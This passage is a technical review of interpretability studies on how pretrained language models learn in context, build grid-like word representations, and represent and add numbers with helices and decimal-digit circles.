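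Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, looked inside the network instead. Dai and colleagues had found that examples in the prompt change a layer's attention output in a similar way to fine-tuning. But they had rescaled the output vectors to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and two unrelated changes r and r′ have length √3 and are perpendicular to z and to each other. The new outputs z + r and z + r′ then have length 2. Rescaling them and subtracting z gives (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2, which have a cosine similarity of 1/4 because they share the component −z/2. Without the rescaling, the similarity would be 0.

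With the corrected measure, an untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets, although an untrained network cannot learn in context. On a second measure, based on attention patterns, the trained network scored clearly higher on three datasets.

Deutch and colleagues also proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis. Ordinary gradient descent updates a layer using information from all the layers above it, which is not available in a single pass through the network. When they updated each layer using only its own prediction of the next token, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

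The regression task showed that attention can carry out a learning procedure within a single forward pass. The finding that training produces gradient descent depended on using numerical data, squared error and a new rule in every sequence. Shen and colleagues suggest that LLaMA instead recognizes the task and uses what it learned in pretraining. If so, the regression models trained on a small set of rules are a closer analogy, because they identify which stored rule applies.

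### Familiar words with new neighbors

Pretrained models have already learned meanings for words, so they can be used to test how models handle symbols that change meaning in a way that small networks cannot. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as *apple*, *bird* and *math*, at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk over the grid, wrote down each word it reached, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, whose task was to continue with a neighbor of the last word. The prompt is in effect a Markov chain with an unfamiliar transition table.

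After enough steps, the model put most of its probability on valid neighbors, and its internal vectors changed too. The researchers averaged the vectors for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In the later layers, the 16 points formed a recognizable grid. When the words were arranged in a ring, *apple* and *orange* were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a late one, matching their positions in the prompt's arrangement.

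To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ |h_i − h_j|²,

where h_i is the average vector for word i and the sum runs over neighboring words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganization is what allows the model to do the task.

Existing meanings persisted when the days of the week appeared in a scrambled ring. The two leading directions still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model learned to follow the new ring.

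Park and colleagues considered whether the model could just be copying earlier transitions. They compared it with a baseline that succeeds once a word has appeared before, and a stricter version that requires two appearances. On a grid of 25 words, these would be right 87% and 60% of the time, respectively, after 50 tokens. The model improved slowly at first and then faster, which fits neither curve. This rules out perfect copying, but not a copying mechanism whose predictions get stronger with each repetition.

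### Copying as an explanation of the grid

Andy Arditi argues for the copying explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), a blog-track post at a machine-learning conference. An induction circuit pairs induction heads with previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbors, so any word the circuit retrieves is a valid answer.

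Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens. He then set the outputs of the top heads to zero and measured accuracy over 16 walks of 1,400 tokens, where accuracy is the total probability the model assigns to valid neighbors. As a control, he did the same to random heads outside the top 32 of either kind. Assigning equal probability to all 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.19.

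| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

Removing 32 induction heads did not destroy the grid, but accuracy fell to 0.40, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing 32 previous-token heads did destroy the grid. The control shows that the number of heads removed does not explain the damage. However, these circuits may be important for much else, so a stricter control would remove heads that matter equally for ordinary text.

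Arditi also explains where the grid comes from. If previous-token heads mix each word's vector with the previous word's vector, then averaging a word's vector over many occurrences mixes in the vectors of all its neighbors. He gave each of 16 grid positions a random vector of 4,096 entries, then added the average of its neighbors' vectors. This step alone was enough to produce the grid.

A ring of ten words shows why. One can split any pattern over the ring into waves that complete k cycles around it. Adding the average of the two neighbors multiplies such a wave by

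1 + cos(2πk/10).

The factor is 1.81 for k = 1, 1.31 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 5, where neighbors have opposite signs and cancel. Random vectors contain all the waves at about equal strength, so the slowest ones dominate after mixing, except for the constant pattern (k = 0), which the analysis removes by subtracting the mean. The sine and cosine for k = 1 are the coordinates of a circle, so the plot shows a ring. Park and colleagues had proved that vectors with minimal energy also show the slowest patterns, provided they do not collapse to a point. Both accounts therefore predict the same plot, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

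### Whether the grid affects the answers

Interventions on the grid are more informative. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues shifted the current word's vector along the two leading directions to another word's position. The most probable answer was then a neighbor of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the shift and 16% after a random shift. They concluded that these directions play some causal role.

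In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication on a personal blog, Ransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was 28% with the top 32 previous-token heads removed, and 20%, close to chance, with the subspace removed as well. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how these heads contribute to the task, not merely a byproduct. The main test used ten prompts with one arrangement of words, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

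Neither test rules out copying. The directions that separate words on the grid also help identify the current word, which an induction head needs to do to search for earlier occurrences. Shifting the vector toward another word could therefore make the head look up the wrong word. The evidence shows that these directions matter to the answer, but not that the network uses them as a map.

A map should be useful for more than predicting the next step. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models predicted valid neighbors reliably when their own reply began with the walk and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the internal geometry was just as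 clear. Copying would explain the difference, since the token just before the answer is then a formatting token instead of a word from the walk.

In another test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. Accuracy on new words reached only about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely inert. The best reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps, had some success but were not reliable.

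The Markov task correctly predicted the main mechanism, since small transformers trained on new transition tables also learn to look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The grid result depended on words that were neighbors on the graph also being next to each other in the prompt. The weekday result depended on pretraining, so no toy task with arbitrary symbols could have predicted it.

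### Adding with a helix

The modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues placed numbers on circles and added them by rotation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same method in three pretrained models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the internal vector for a number *a* by a linear combination of nine functions: *a* itself, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalized helix because it combines circles with steady movement along a line.

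To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum and replaced the first number's vector with the helix approximation for a different number. This raised the score of the corresponding new answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the other number's actual vector. An approximation using the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial approximation by 3.1. The helix did worse than the nine directions on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so it probably does not capture everything the model stores about numbers.

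In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later ones turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would complete the rotation. Their evidence therefore covers only the inputs and outputs of this step, and it remains open here too whether the model uses the clock or pizza algorithm. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

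### Reading decimal digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. For example, an answer of 633 instead of 833 is off by 200 but has only one wrong digit.

Probes trained to read each digit from a number's internal vector, as one of ten points on a circle, recovered all the digits of new numbers with 91% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Llama 3 8B has one token for each number up to 999, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit. Probes for digits in most other bases had an accuracy of no more than about 20%, and probes that represented the whole number as a point on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

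Levy and Geva then reversed a digit's position on its circle, which should shift the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the digit directions affect the output, but they are clearly not the only place where the model stores the number.

### Whether the helix and the digits conflict

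The two descriptions agree exactly for the units digit, because a wave with period 10 depends only on that digit. They differ for the tens digit, because the phase of a wave with period 100 advances by 3.6° with every number, while the position on a true tens-digit circle stays the same for ten numbers and then jumps by 36°.

| Number | Angle on the wave with period 100 | Angle on the tens-digit circle |
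|---|---|---|
| 37 | 133° | 108° |
| 39 | 140° | 108° |
| 40 | 144° | 144° |

A probe could read the tens digit correctly from either. If it rotates the smooth wave back by 16.2°, half the angle that each group of ten spans, every number from 0 to 99 lies closest to the correct digit. The margin is only 1.8° for numbers ending in 0 or 9, so noise would cause errors there. The digit probes' high accuracy is therefore compatible with a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a kind of generalized helix. Comparing the vectors for 39 and 40 would be a better test.

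The accounts can conflict about how a model adds. For 37 + 25, the smooth angles are 133.2° and 90°, and their sum, 223.2°, is the position of 62, so it already includes the carry from the units. On tens-digit circles, 3 and 2 give 5, and the model needs a separate carry to reach 6. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites studies of models with about seven billion parameters that found attention heads for carries and separate steps for adding columns. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. A model could use both methods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow for this.

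Results from the modular task correctly predicted that networks trained on text would represent numbers with circles and use them to add. Which circles a network used depended on the set-up. With arbitrary tokens and a prime modulus, the network of Nanda and colleagues used frequencies such as 14 and 35, while the pretrained models use periods that fit decimal notation. The interventions show that the models use these periods to add. The periods alone would be weak evidence of this, since Fu and colleagues found spikes at the same periods in raw counts of numbers in text. Unlike modular addition, ordinary addition also requires the linear part of the helix, or some other measure of size, because none of the four circles can distinguish 62 from 162.
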